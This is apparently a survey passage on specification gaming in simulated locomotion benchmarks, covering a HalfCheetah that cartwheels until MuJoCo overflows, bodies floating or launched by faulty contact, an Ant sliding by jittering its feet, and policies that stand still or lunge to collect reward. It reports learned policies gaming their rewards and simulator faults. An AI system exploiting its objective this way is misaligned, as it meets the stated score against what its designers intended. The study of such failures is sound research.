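The planning horizon probably matters too. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 runs that differed only in their horizon, from 5 to 60 steps. Those with short horizons did well for the first ten episodes but never learned the gaits with higher returns. A quarter-second horizon may include only the reward lost by falling over, while a three-second horizon can also include the reward from the speed gained afterwards. But a long horizon needs accurate predictions, and the runs with long horizons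 did worse at first.

One could test the backtracking explanation directly by saving a copy of each run just before PBT-BT replaced it, then continuing to train that copy. If many of these copies learned to roll, backtracking was the cause. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Where the overflow came from

The rolling gait and the overflow need separate explanations. Rolling earned reward because of the reward formula, and would have done so even in a simulator that never failed. The overflow brought no benefit, because runs that hit the error stopped training. It was still common. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a search once a third of its runs had failed this way, which happened in several searches.

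In one caption they blame a bug in MuJoCo that caused numerical overflow, and in another a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that let the forward speed rise to infinity. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, an article by four of the team (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives the approximate text of the error message, which warns of a "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0" at a simulated time of 40.42 seconds. "Nan" stands for "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation. QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations, and its first entry (DOF 0) is HalfCheetah's forward motion. The failure therefore occurred about four-fifths of the way through the 50-second episode, while MuJoCo was calculating how the body would accelerate.

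The calculation must have become unstable before the overflow, because a computer can store numbers far larger than 50 or even 50,000 metres per second. The instability may have come from the size of the time step. HalfCheetah's physics advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so at 50 metres per second the body travels half a metre in each one. As the body rolls at that speed, the legs also move up and down very fast. A foot could be above the ground at one step and well below it at the next, and the simulator might then push it out with an enormous force. This explanation would fit Tassa and colleagues' observation that most instability in these simulators comes from the time step, but nobody appears to have tested it on the cartwheeling HalfCheetah.

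Both captions are partly right. The calculation failed inside MuJoCo, but the HalfCheetah task sets the time step, defines the body and lets it roll without limit. "Bug" may be the wrong word in either case, since neither the paper nor the article identifies a coding error, and any simulator with a fixed time step will become inaccurate if a body moves fast enough.

The overflow can also happen without the learned networks that PETS uses to predict motion. In *MBRL-Lib*, a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021) ran a CEM planner that used the real simulator in place of learned predictions. On version 2 of HalfCheetah, the run crashed with an overflow error after 679 steps, with a return of 20,215.78. That is about 30 points per step, so the body averaged roughly 30 metres per second. Pineda and colleagues don't describe the gait, but the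 speed is about three times that of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary runners.

The highest speeds may not have been physically legitimate. If the simulator was already miscalculating contact forces before it failed, some of the errors may have added energy to the body, and faulty physics would then account for part of the 50,000. This could be checked by tracking the body's energy or by replaying the commands with a shorter time step. If rolling still beat running with the shorter step but the top speed fell, the gait would be a reward exploit whose score had been inflated by a simulator fault.

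### How the case was recorded, and who else saw it

Zhang and colleagues noticed the gait while tuning PETS and put a video of it in their paper's supplementary material. Lambert and colleagues' article, first published on the Berkeley AI research blog, includes animations of the expected run and the cartwheel. The case is better documented than most stories of this kind because it has a first-hand written account, a video and published returns.

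The video also made the case famous. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert recalls that his Twitter thread about the paper went viral and that DeepMind included the case in its list of specification gaming examples, a collection of AI systems that met a stated goal in unintended ways. Years later, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, he used it as an example of what happens when an optimiser is too strong for a brittle simulated environment. Lambert co-wrote the paper, so his accounts are reliable about what the team saw but add no independent evidence.

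About six months before Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared, Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) reported the rolling gait in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*. They ran an improved CEM planner on version 3 of HalfCheetah and added a heavy penalty for large torso angles to prevent a rolling motion that they say is "commonly found by strong optimization schemes". Their planner used MuJoCo itself to predict motion, so the rolling, like the overflow, doesn't depend on errors in a learned model.

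Pinneri and colleagues don't report how often HalfCheetah rolled without the penalty or what it scored. With the penalty, their planner averaged 8,756 over 50 runs when it could try 500 sequences per step. This is close to the 10,000 Zhang and colleagues report for fast running and far below their figure for rolling. The comparison is rough because the planners differ, but it is consistent with a score of about 10,000 for a HalfCheetah that has to stay upright.

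The crash reported in *MBRL-Lib* is weaker as a reproduction because three of that paper's five authors (Luis Pineda, Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra) also worked on the tuning paper. It still shows that the overflow occurs with different software and another version of the task. No other group appears to have repeated the full tuning experiment.

*MBRL-Lib* also includes a new implementation of PETS, which scored much lower on HalfCheetah than the original code. Pineda and colleagues attribute this partly to two features of the original. It applies a hand-designed transformation to the observations before the networks receive them, and it gives the planner the exact reward formula. The new version used unmodified observations and had to learn the reward. Restoring both features raised the scores, but not to the level of the original code. Pineda and colleagues don't explain the rest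 of the gap or mention the cartwheeling gait. Their version of MBPO also scored well below the original on HalfCheetah, for reasons they were still investigating.

Researchers who plan motions for HalfCheetah still add their own posture rules. *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a planner that discards any simulated trajectory in which the torso tilts too far or drops too low, and adds a reward term for alternating foot contact. The paper presents the torso limits as a way to prevent tipping over and slumping, but the tilt limit would also rule out a cartwheel.

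## Bodies that float, launch or slide through faulty contact

The HalfCheetahs that cartwheeled until MuJoCo overflowed gained nothing from the overflow itself, but in other cases errors in the simulated physics seem to have moved the body and so produced the reward. *DMAP* (Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis, 2022) describes a HalfCheetah that travelled forward without touching the ground.

### A HalfCheetah in the air

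To train policies that could cope with a changing body, Chiappa and colleagues gave PyBullet's HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker and Hopper new proportions at the start of every episode. They trained with SAC, using five seeds per experiment. In the setting with the most variation, a limb's length and thickness could each differ from normal by up to 50%, so some HalfCheetahs had very light limbs and could move their legs at very high speed. PyBullet then let the body advance through the air, "seemingly ignoring gravity".

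The team stopped the floating by clipping changes to limb length and thickness at −0.3, so every limb kept at least 70% of its normal size. Only HalfCheetah needed this limit, and only in the most variable setting.

The limit could matter so much because shrinking a limb makes it much easier to swing. At constant density, a limb's resistance to rotation about its joint is proportional to the square of its thickness and the cube of its length. Halving both makes the limb about 32 times easier to swing, while reducing both to 70% makes it only about six times easier. By this rough calculation, with motor strength unchanged, the clipping would have cut the legs' highest possible acceleration to roughly a fifth of what it would be at half size.

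Many running animals leave the ground at every stride, so doing so is not suspicious in itself. A body in the air can't hold itself up by moving its legs, because the forces between its parts cancel out. If it takes off with an upward speed of 1 metre per second, it lands at the same height about 0.2 seconds later. A much longer flight at that take-off speed would show that the physics was wrong. Chiappa and colleagues don't report how long the flights lasted, how they noticed them, how many seeds produced them or which of their five network designs was involved.

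Floating may have earned reward partly because a HalfCheetah that stays in the air can't trigger the ground-contact rule for ending an episode. PyBullet's HalfCheetah episodes can end early, unlike those in the MuJoCo version. According to *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), this happens when the body pitches too far or when any of four leg segments touches the ground. Judging by the order in which Chiappa and colleagues list the contact sensors, those segments are the shins and thighs.

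This was probably a simulator fault, but not necessarily a contact fault, since the body wasn't touching anything. Clipping the limbs changed the body but not the physics, so it doesn't show which calculation failed. Chiappa and colleagues report no trial with a shorter time step or another physics engine.

### How a simulator can produce a false push

A physics simulator handles contact in three stages at every time step:

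1. It finds the shapes that touch or overlap, and measures the depth of each overlap and the direction in which the shapes should separate.
2. It calculates a force that pushes them apart, plus friction along the surface. Friction can't exceed the separating force multiplied by a friction coefficient.
3. It combines these forces with gravity and the motor torques to update every velocity and position.

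A fast foot can sink well into the ground between one simulation time step and the next, as may have happened to the cartwheeling HalfCheetah. At 5 metres per second, with time steps of 5 milliseconds, it can sink 2.5 centimetres. If the simulator then pushes the foot out very quickly, it leaves the ground at a speed that no real floor would give it.

MuJoCo spreads this correction over several steps. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) gives its approximation as:

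r̈ ≈ (1 − d(r)) r̈_s + d(r) r̈_B, where r̈_B = −(k r + b ṙ)

Here r is the overlap, ṙ is its rate of change and r̈ is its acceleration. r̈_s is the acceleration that gravity and inertia would cause without contact, and r̈_B is the acceleration of a damped spring with stiffness k and damping b. The function d(r), usually close to 1, sets how far the spring overrides the free motion. A deeper overlap therefore produces a stronger push, as *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) also points out. Users can adjust the spring with the solref setting and d(r) with the solimp setting.

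PhysX, Nvidia's engine, removes an overlap between two bodies within a single step unless the user limits the speed of separation. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in tests of robot arms. In one episode, an arm placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 metres per second. Across 99 such events in the same task, the median overlap between can and basket in PhysX's output was 21.5 millimetres. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a separation speed of 5.4 metres per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 metres per second. If that change were entirely upwards, the can would rise about a metre.

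In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, PhysX's collision detection falsely registered overlaps between pieces that were a median of 15 millimetres apart. A fixed threshold caused the error, and reducing it almost eliminated the ejections.

They also placed the can in 300 resting positions with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them, but in none when the separation speed was limited to 0.1 metres per second. MuJoCo threw it out in 5% of positions with default settings, and in 42% when they cut its overlap-removal time from 20 to 8 milliseconds. Letting PhysX run more rounds of its contact calculation nearly doubled the can's exit speed, because the extra rounds removed the false overlap more completely.

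These experiments involved no walking bodies, and no policy had learned to exploit the ejections. But they show how hard faulty contact can push a body, and a policy that could trigger such a push under its own feet could easily gain speed.

Extreme joint movement can cause a different error, which may better explain the floating HalfCheetah. When a motor swings a leg, the torso experiences an equal and opposite torque, so the body as a whole gains no momentum. A simulator that works in finite time steps only approximates this balance, and the error tends to grow as the limbs move faster. If the errors mostly point the same way, they can move the body upwards or forwards even when it isn't touching the ground. Joint limits are another possible source of error, because the simulator must push back any joint that overshoots.

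### Launches in PyBullet

PyBullet's user forum has some first-hand reports of flight. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, tingxfan trained the Humanoid with a "curiosity-driven" version of PPO and posted a video of it flying. Curiosity methods reward a policy for reaching states that are unfamiliar or hard to predict. A fault that throws the body into the air creates many such states, so flying could have earned reward even without forward progress. tingxfan doesn't say whether the normal task reward also applied.

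Two other users replied with similar problems. One had a robot that flew off whenever it began to fall. The other was training a quadruped to jump, and it learned to fly, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's creator, suggested several possible causes, including joints hitting their limits, excessive torques and too large a time step. He recommended smaller torques and shorter time steps. Nobody in the thread reported trying this or named a PyBullet version.

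m_kramar, in *Applying torque control makes object fly away from the secene*, did vary the time step, in a script with no learning. It applied a constant torque to one joint of a Laikago, a four-legged robot, and the robot flew away. Shortening the step from 1/300 to 1/400 of a second stopped this, as did lowering the torque command from 62 to 60. The script always ran for 1,000 steps, so the shorter step also reduced the simulated time from 3.3 to 2.5 seconds, and a later launch would have gone unseen. Another user had the same problem and found that changing the time step didn't help.

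The Laikago example suggests that a learning algorithm could easily find such a fault, since a slightly larger torque at one joint might be enough to trigger it. The cause is still uncertain. The script turned on collisions between the lower legs, so the push could have come from overlapping legs or from the joint itself.

Stiff joints can cause jumps in other engines too. In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about its Isaac Sim simulator, the respondent attributes the jumps to very stiff joint motors with no damping, and recommends reducing the stiffness, adding damping or using a smaller time step.

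PyBullet's termination rules may also encourage flight. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* lists minimum heights for Hopper, Ant and Humanoid but no maximum, so a body that shoots upwards can keep collecting reward. MuJoCo's standard Ant and Humanoid tasks also have a maximum, so a policy that launched either body would soon end the episode and lose the remaining reward. This might be one reason the flight reports come from PyBullet, although the two engines also calculate contact differently.

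### An Ant that slid by jittering its feet

The best-documented example of sliding is in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a physical robot modelled on Gymnasium's Ant, at about a third of its size, and a matching MuJoCo simulation. In early experiments, policies earned high reward by rapidly jittering the simulated feet, which moved the body forward. This didn't work on the real robot.

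Vibration can move real objects, as when a phone buzzes across a table, so the jitter alone didn't prove that the simulated physics was wrong. The failure on the real robot is better evidence of inaccurate simulated contact, but the real motors may instead have been too slow to follow the commands.

Lupu and colleagues tested the contact more directly by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the body slid along the ground. They then changed solref and solimp until the commands no longer made it slide, which suggests that the contact model was at least part of the cause. They also added a 0.12-second lag to the simulated motors to reduce jerky movement, which would also have made jittering harder.

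They describe the early runs as unreported and give no returns, number of seeds or MuJoCo version. The algorithm was probably SAC, which they used for the other policies they trained in simulation and transferred to the robot. They don't mention trying a shorter time step or a second engine, although a trial on the real robot is more informative than either.

They later trained 2,304 policies in simulation, presumably with the corrected contact settings, and tried ten of them on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction. But the fastest policy in simulation was only sixth fastest on the robot, so removing one exploit didn't make the simulator reliable for predicting speed.

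Other work confirms that feet slip too easily under MuJoCo's default settings. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot's feet slid while it stood still. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) attributes such slipping to the solver's inability to enforce friction. To address this, the paper raised impratio, a setting that affects the trade-off between sliding and sinking into the ground, from 1 to 100. This increased the computing time for each round of planning from about 10 to 20 milliseconds.

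*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* also made friction stricter and found less drift, but judged the resulting grip unrealistically good. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026), a MuJoCo model with softened contact overestimated a robot's speed because the forces on its sunken feet were inaccurate.

No first-hand report seems to show Gym's standard Hopper, Ant or Humanoid launching itself or gliding on one limb because of a contact fault in MuJoCo. The Open Ant differs from Gym's Ant in size, weight and motor control, so its slide is evidence of what MuJoCo can allow, but not of how often the benchmark Ant slides.

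### Unusual motions in a game of tag

The most recent report is only a suspicion. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag. Their task suite, MJTag, puts two Unitree G1 robots in an arena, where one chases the other. They used PPO in MuJoCo Warp to train a single policy for both roles against earlier copies of itself. The physics advanced in 5-millisecond steps, and the policy issued new commands every 20 milliseconds.

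The robots earned rewards mainly by winning. For each tag, the chaser gained 5 points and the other robot lost 5, while a robot that fell or left the arena lost 10. The reward also included small terms for changing the distance between the robots and for pushing joints to their limits, but none for moving naturally. The robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive, and they often moved in unusual ways. Hogg and colleagues write that some of these motions may be exploits of the simulator's contact model rather than poor play, and that they have "not yet separated the two".

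No particular motion is identified as an exploit, and no suspicious contact forces are reported. Some of the odd motions could be good play even under accurate physics. A tag counts when the robots come within half a metre of each other horizontally, so a chaser can gain from diving even if it lands badly. All the results come from one seed, so they can't show whether another run would produce the same motions.

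Zhou and colleagues' software records the motor commands at every physics step, rebuilds the scene from its seed and replays the episode exactly. To test whether a physics setting affected the outcome, it can change that setting just before the suspicious event and keep the commands the same. In the can-and-basket task, one policy had 21 failed episodes in which the can was ejected. When these were replayed with a limit on separation speed, 18 succeeded.

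For MJTag, the equivalent test would replay an unusual lunge with a 2.5-millisecond time step, then with stiffer contact or stricter friction. If the robot lost most of its extra speed, the motion depended on the simulator's approximations. The comparison should cover only a fraction of a second, because a humanoid needs constant correction to stay upright, and recorded commands soon become wrong for a body that has moved slightly differently. The test should also replay ordinary strides with the same changes, to show how much difference to expect from a legitimate movement.

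It would also help to compare the body's energy with the energy its motors supply, allowing for energy already stored in the soft contact. This would expose a false push but could miss a slide caused by weak friction. Hogg and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run both tests.

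## Hopper, Walker2d and Ant standing still, lunging or dragging a leg

Researchers have trained Hopper, Walker2d and Ant policies that stand still and collect the survival bonus. Other policies dive forward and fall, and some Walker2d policies run on one leg while dragging the other. The researchers mostly attribute these behaviours to the reward, the training method or the strength of the motors, rather than to simulator faults.

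### Why standing still pays

Under the Farama Foundation's default settings, a Hopper that stands in place for all 1,000 steps (8 seconds of simulated time) scores between 997 and 1,000 points, because it earns a bonus of 1 per step and loses at most 3 points in total to the control cost.

Hopping at 2 metres per second for the whole episode would earn about 3,000 points, but a partly trained policy usually falls early. If it averages v metres per second and falls after n steps, it earns about n(1 + v) points. At 1 metre per second, it has to stay up for more than 500 steps, or 4 seconds, to earn more than it would by standing still. If it falls after 50 steps at that speed, it earns only 100 points, a tenth of the return for standing. If most small changes to a standing policy lead to falls like this, training won't keep them, and standing is a local optimum.

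Ant's control cost further favours standing still. With all eight motors at half their maximum command, the penalty is 0.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1 point per step, which cancels the survival bonus. Even if it never falls, an Ant using its motors this much has to average more than 1 metre per second to outscore one that stands still without using them.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran into this trap with augmented random search (ARS). With the standard rewards, ARS found policies that made the bodies stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues explain that the bonus discourages the search from exploring policies that fall early, which it needs to do to discover a gait. They therefore subtracted the bonus when training on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and restored it when testing the finished policies.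 (The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, leaves this explanation to an appendix.)

Mania et al. suspect that the designers added the survival bonus to help policies that choose their commands partly at random. The randomness keeps the body moving whatever the policy has learned. An ARS policy always gives the same command in the same state, so it can hold a pose indefinitely.

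The bonus also makes some published measures of success doubtful. Mania and colleagues object to the return thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 that other papers had used for Humanoid, because a Humanoid that stands still and falls forward at the very end can score slightly above the 5,000 it gets from the bonus. Their own threshold was 6,000.

Other algorithms and bodies also get stuck standing still. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) optimised an Ant's body and policy together on a slope, and in seven of eight seeds the Ant only balanced in place. According to the paper, the policy couldn't get enough of the trial bodies moving early in training, so it converged on standing. The optimisation then favoured large bodies that balance with little energy, which made walking even harder. With modified training, all eight seeds avoided this outcome and earned more under the original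 reward, so standing had been a local optimum.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that policies get stuck standing still more often when standing is easier to learn. They had policies output target joint angles instead of torques, with a simple controller driving each joint towards its target. A policy could then stand by giving the same output forever. PyBullet's Walker2D got stuck more severely than the other bodies. To get it walking, they first trained it for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses, then returned to the normal start.

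### When a lunge pays more

Without the bonus, standing still earns nothing, so any forward movement scores higher. Hopper receives a reward for its speed at each 0.008-second time step, which adds up to 125 points per metre. A half-metre dive earns about 62 points, and a policy that can't yet hop has little future reward to lose by falling.

With the bonus in place, a lunge looks like a terrible choice. One that ends after 50 steps would have to average 19 metres per second to match the 1,000 points for standing. But most learning algorithms don't maximise the plain total. They discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, often with γ = 0.99. Standing for a long time is then worth only about b/(1 − γ), where b is the bonus per step, or 100 points for Hopper. If control costs are ignored, a lunge of n steps at average speed v is worth more than standing when:

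v > b γⁿ / (1 − γⁿ)

With a bonus of 1, a 50-step lunge needs a speed of only about 1.5 metres per second to beat standing still under discounting, or 0.6 metres in 0.4 seconds. A hard push from the leg might achieve that. With a bonus of 5, the lunge needs 7.7 metres per second, and with no bonus any forward speed is enough. An algorithm that discounts rewards can therefore prefer a lunge to standing still even when the lunge has a much lower reported return. ARS compares undiscounted totals, which may be one reason it was so prone to standing still.

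An experiment by Reda and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained PyBullet's Walker2D using TD3 with γ = 0.99 and a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5, averaged ten runs for each value, and scored every policy without the bonus. The default bonus of 1 did much better than 0 or 5. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small, and balanced without ever stepping forward when it was too large. PyBullet's reward and time step differ from MuJoCo's, so the speeds calculated above don't apply here.

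Reda and colleagues found that the bonus is necessary, which seems to conflict with Mania and colleagues' decision to remove it. However, they used different algorithms. TD3 adds fresh noise to each command and discounts future rewards, while ARS tests a changed policy over a whole episode and scores it on total reward. No one seems to have compared the two methods on the same Walker2d across a range of bonuses.

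*A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) names "diving forward" as a gait that Hopper should avoid. Duan and colleagues, whose benchmark software the paper used, also warn of dives. Both warnings are general and do not describe a particular run.

The best-documented lunge is a sensible response to a time limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained PPO on version 1 of Hopper with ten seeds. In one set of runs, they added the time remaining to the policy's inputs. Those policies learned to hop, then throw the body forward just before time ran out, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The Hopper would have fallen if the episode had continued, but by then it had no future reward to lose. The lunge maximises distance within the time limit, so it counts as a reward exploit only if the designer wanted a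 gait that could continue indefinitely.

In the same experiments, Hopper learned to stand still and collect the bonus when Pardo and colleagues trained it using PPO with no discounting (γ = 1) and withheld the remaining time. The lack of discounting makes standing more valuable, but it can't fully explain this behaviour. When the agent can't observe the remaining time, the same pose has a high value early in an episode and a low one near the end, so the policy trains on conflicting estimates.

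For tasks meant to continue past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend using r + γv(s′) as the learning target at a time-out, where r is the last reward, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the estimated value of the state the body was in when time ran out. At a real fall, the target is just r. This removes the incentive to dive at the end. A Hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours. The code and videos are public.

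### The failed Walker2d seeds

Mania and colleagues ran ARS with 100 seeds on each task. ARS succeeded on only about 20% of the Walker2d seeds, compared with about 70% on the other tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 20 successes in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

The usual test with a few seeds had hidden the problem. On three fixed seeds, ARS needed an average of 24,000 episodes to reach a return of 4,390 on Walker2d. If each seed had a 20% chance of success, three random seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time. But the team had chosen the hyperparameters by their results on those three seeds, so the hyperparameters probably suited those seeds unusually well.

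Mania and colleagues had already removed the bonus from training, so the 80% failure rate shouldn't be read as a count of Walker2ds that stood still. They attribute failures in general to too little training for some seeds and local optima for others. They don't say how many Walker2d seeds belonged to each group, and the odd gaits they describe are all Humanoid's. Reda and colleagues' result without a bonus suggests that some of the Walker2ds may have been lunging, but this is a guess.

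The final returns of the failed seeds could narrow this down, because the tests included the bonus. A Walker2d that stood still for the whole episode would score about 1,000, and one that lunged and fell within 50 steps would probably score a few hundred at most. A slow but stable gait would score above 1,000. The best ARS policy for Walker2d scored 11,389, which corresponds to about 10.4 metres per second, so much better gaits were possible.

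### Dragging a leg

*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* gives the clearest first-hand account of leg-dragging. It trained PPO on a copy of Gym's Walker2d in another simulator, DART. Depending on the policy network's initial weights, the walker learned to run normally, hop on both legs, or run on one leg and drag the other. The paper doesn't report how many policies learned each gait or what returns they earned, so it is unclear whether dragging was a local optimum or another good solution.

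MuJoCo's soft contact can't explain the dragging in DART, which calculates contact forces that prevent bodies from overlapping. A plausible explanation is that the policy first learns a workable gait by pushing with one leg. Using the other leg then risks a fall, and the reward has no term for symmetry.

The paper, a study of how policies transfer between simulators, added a training term that penalises asymmetric control so that the gaits would be comparable. All the policies then learned a symmetric running gait. This shows that the body could run symmetrically, but not that a symmetric gait earned more of the original reward.

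They suspected a different cause for the hopping: Walker2d's ankles might be too strong. Cutting the ankle torque limit from 100 to 20 reliably produced gaits closer to human running. However, Reda and colleagues describe earlier PPO experiments in which lower torque limits made policies more likely to get stuck, and below a certain limit the body couldn't walk at all. They suggest starting with strong motors and weakening them during training.

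### Hopper and Ant without a termination rule

The termination rule that discourages early attempts at walking also prevents some stranger gaits. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) reports that when its agents received no termination signal, Hopper moved by "rolling" and Ant by "wiggling", and that both gaits could match the usual ones in speed. The paper added a height term to the reward to restore normal posture.

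*Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) lists a similar reward for a Hopper with no termination rule, with a penalty of 3 × (height − 1.3)² per step. A Hopper rolling with its torso 0.3 metres off the ground would lose 3 points per step, so it would need to travel 3 metres per second faster than an upright one to get the same reward. The Control Suite's Hopper also continues after a fall, but Voelcker and colleagues point out that it gets no reward while toppled.

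"Wiggling" could describe an Ant on its feet or on its back, so this report doesn't establish that Ants flip over or walk on fewer than four legs. The evidence for a shuffling Hopper is also indirect. *Habitats* (2026), a paper on generating new goals for simulated bodies, includes a Hopper reward for long forward bounds. The episode ends if the torso drops too low, to prevent "dragging or collapse", and the paper contrasts the resulting bounds with "low, shuffling hops". These phrases describe what the reward was designed to avoid, not a Hopper observed shuffling under the standard reward.

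### Gaits learned from a narrow set of starting poses

Even a Walker2d that walks well may depend on conditions that rarely change in training. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained simple policies on version 1 of the Gym tasks with a natural policy gradient method, a relative of TRPO. They argue that the termination rules and nearly identical starting poses together produce "trajectory-centric" policies, which work only in the small range of states they visit during training. Their walker moved very well when it started upright and close to its normal walking cycle, but small pushes made it fall, and it couldn't get up.

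The team then trained from more varied starts, including some with the walker lying on the ground. They removed the termination rules and added a penalty for having the torso at the wrong height. Hopper and Walker2d learned to get up and keep moving, and policies trained this way were more robust to pushes. The team also made some bodies heavier or their motors weaker, and reports that this produced more realistic-looking motion. Their main concern was robustness, and they don't report whether varied starts prevent gaits such as dragging a leg.

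Reda and colleagues measured the same weakness with TD3 in PyBullet. Walker2D policies trained from the normal, narrow range of starting poses scored 2,459 when tested from that range. When the starting joint angles varied over 30% of their permitted range, these policies scored only 644, while policies trained on the wider starts scored 2,359. Over the full range, the scores fell to 10 and 585 respectively. HalfCheetah did not show this weakness, and over the full range its policies scored 2,118 when trained from narrow starts and 2,002 when trained from wide ones. Reda and colleagues think this is because HalfCheetah settles into a stable position after dropping to the ground, so different starting poses soon lead to similar states.

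## Humanoids that hop, walk backwards or swirl

When Mania and colleagues ran augmented random search (ARS) with 100 seeds on Humanoid, some of the humanoids learned to hop on one leg, some to walk backwards and some to move in a swirling motion. Few other reports of odd gaits cover so many runs, but the study is a limited guide to how common these gaits are because the team published counts for returns and training times but not for gaits.

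"Backwards" presumably means the Humanoid moved back-first in the rewarded direction. Moving the other way would have given it a negative speed, which training would have discouraged.

### How augmented random search works

An ARS policy is a single matrix of weights, M, with no neural network. At each time step it calculates the motor commands a from the sensed numbers x:

a = M Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

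Here μ is the running average of each input and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the inputs' variances. The policy subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation, then makes each command a weighted sum of the results. The older Humanoid has 376 inputs, according to the Farama Foundation, and 17 motors, so M has 6,392 entries. The policy has no clock or memory, so any rhythm in its gait arises because each movement changes the joint angles and velocities, which change the next commands.

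Training adjusts M as follows:

1. Every entry of M starts at zero, so the motors do nothing.
2. The program draws N random matrices, δ₁ to δ_N, of the same shape as M. Each is a direction in which M could change.
3. It runs two episodes for each direction, one with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
4. It ranks the directions by the better of their two returns and keeps the best b of them.
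5. It changes the weights to M + (α / bσ_R) Σ_k (r_k⁺ − r_k⁻) δ_k. The sum runs over the directions kept, r_k⁺ and r_k⁻ are the two returns for direction k, α is the step size, and σ_R is the standard deviation of all the returns in the sum.
6. It updates the averages and variances of the inputs, then returns to step 2.

If the plus version of one direction earns 900 and the minus version earns 400, the update moves M towards the plus version in proportion to the gap of 500. If both versions earn the same, that direction has no effect.

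The team skipped the optional step 4 for Humanoid in the 100-seed test, so all 230 directions contributed to each update. At two episodes per direction, each update took 460 episodes. On the three seeds used for tuning, Humanoid needed an average of 142,600 episodes, or 310 updates, to reach a return of 6,000.

The team couldn't train Humanoid without rescaling the inputs. If one input ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, changing the first input's weight affects the commands far more than changing the second's by the same amount. Dividing by σ_R limits the size of the updates later in training. Once Humanoid moves well, a small change to its weights can make it fall early, so the returns vary much more than they did at the start. Without the division, the updates after 300 rounds would have been about a thousand times larger than the first ones.

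ARS compares only the total reward from each episode, so a hop and a stride that cover the same distance with the same control penalty score the same. An early update may favour either one by chance.

### What the team counted

For each task, Mania and colleagues published the 100 seeds' returns during training as percentile bands. For Humanoid, the bands cover the bottom 30 seeds, the middle 40 and the top 30.

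They also measured how long Humanoid took to reach an average return of 6,000. On a machine with 48 processors, 10 seeds reached it within 10 minutes, 25 within 13 minutes, 50 within 21 minutes and 75 within 45 minutes. The other 25 seeds took longer or never reached it, and the paper doesn't report how many were in each group.

The paper reports that the odd gaits appeared on the seeds that trained slowly. It doesn't give the number of seeds that produced hopping, backward walking or swirling, the return of each gait, or any rule for classifying them. It also doesn't say whether anyone watched all 100 policies. In the introduction to the conference version, Mania and colleagues write that they measured how often ARS finds policies with suboptimal gaits, but the main results show only returns, which can't identify a gait, especially when very different gaits can earn similar returns.

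*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a survey by one of the three inventors of ARS, comes closest to giving a rate for odd gaits. Recht writes that Humanoid was slow to train on almost a quarter of the seeds, and calls the gaits on those seeds "rather peculiar". For 25 seeds in 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 34%. This estimates how often training is slow, so it would overestimate the rate of odd gaits if some slow seeds produced ordinary walking, and underestimate it if some fast seeds produced hopping or swirling.

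Recht's videos suggest that fast training didn't guarantee a normal gait. Four of them show Humanoids whose policies reach the 6,000 threshold, and Recht thinks none looks particularly realistic. A fifth shows the highest-scoring policy, with a return of 11,600, in what Recht calls a "very goofy" gait that might not work in reality. According to the paper, 11,600 was the best result over all the settings tried on the three tuning seeds, so this policy didn't come from the 100-seed test. Odd gaits therefore also occurred outside the slow quarter of those runs. But five chosen videos can't show how common these gaits are, and Recht doesn't explain how the four at the threshold were selected.

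### Why very different gaits can reach 6,000

Mania and colleagues used version 1 of Humanoid, which has the same survival bonus as the current version. The bonus can supply 5,000 of the 6,000 points, so the policy has to earn only the other 1,000 by moving, an average of 1 point per step.

The paper doesn't list version 1's other weights. If they matched the current ones, the required speed v follows from:

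1.25v − c = 1

The control cost c is between 0 and 0.27 per step, so v is between 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, which is slower than most people walk. Penalties for hard contact with the ground would raise v a little.

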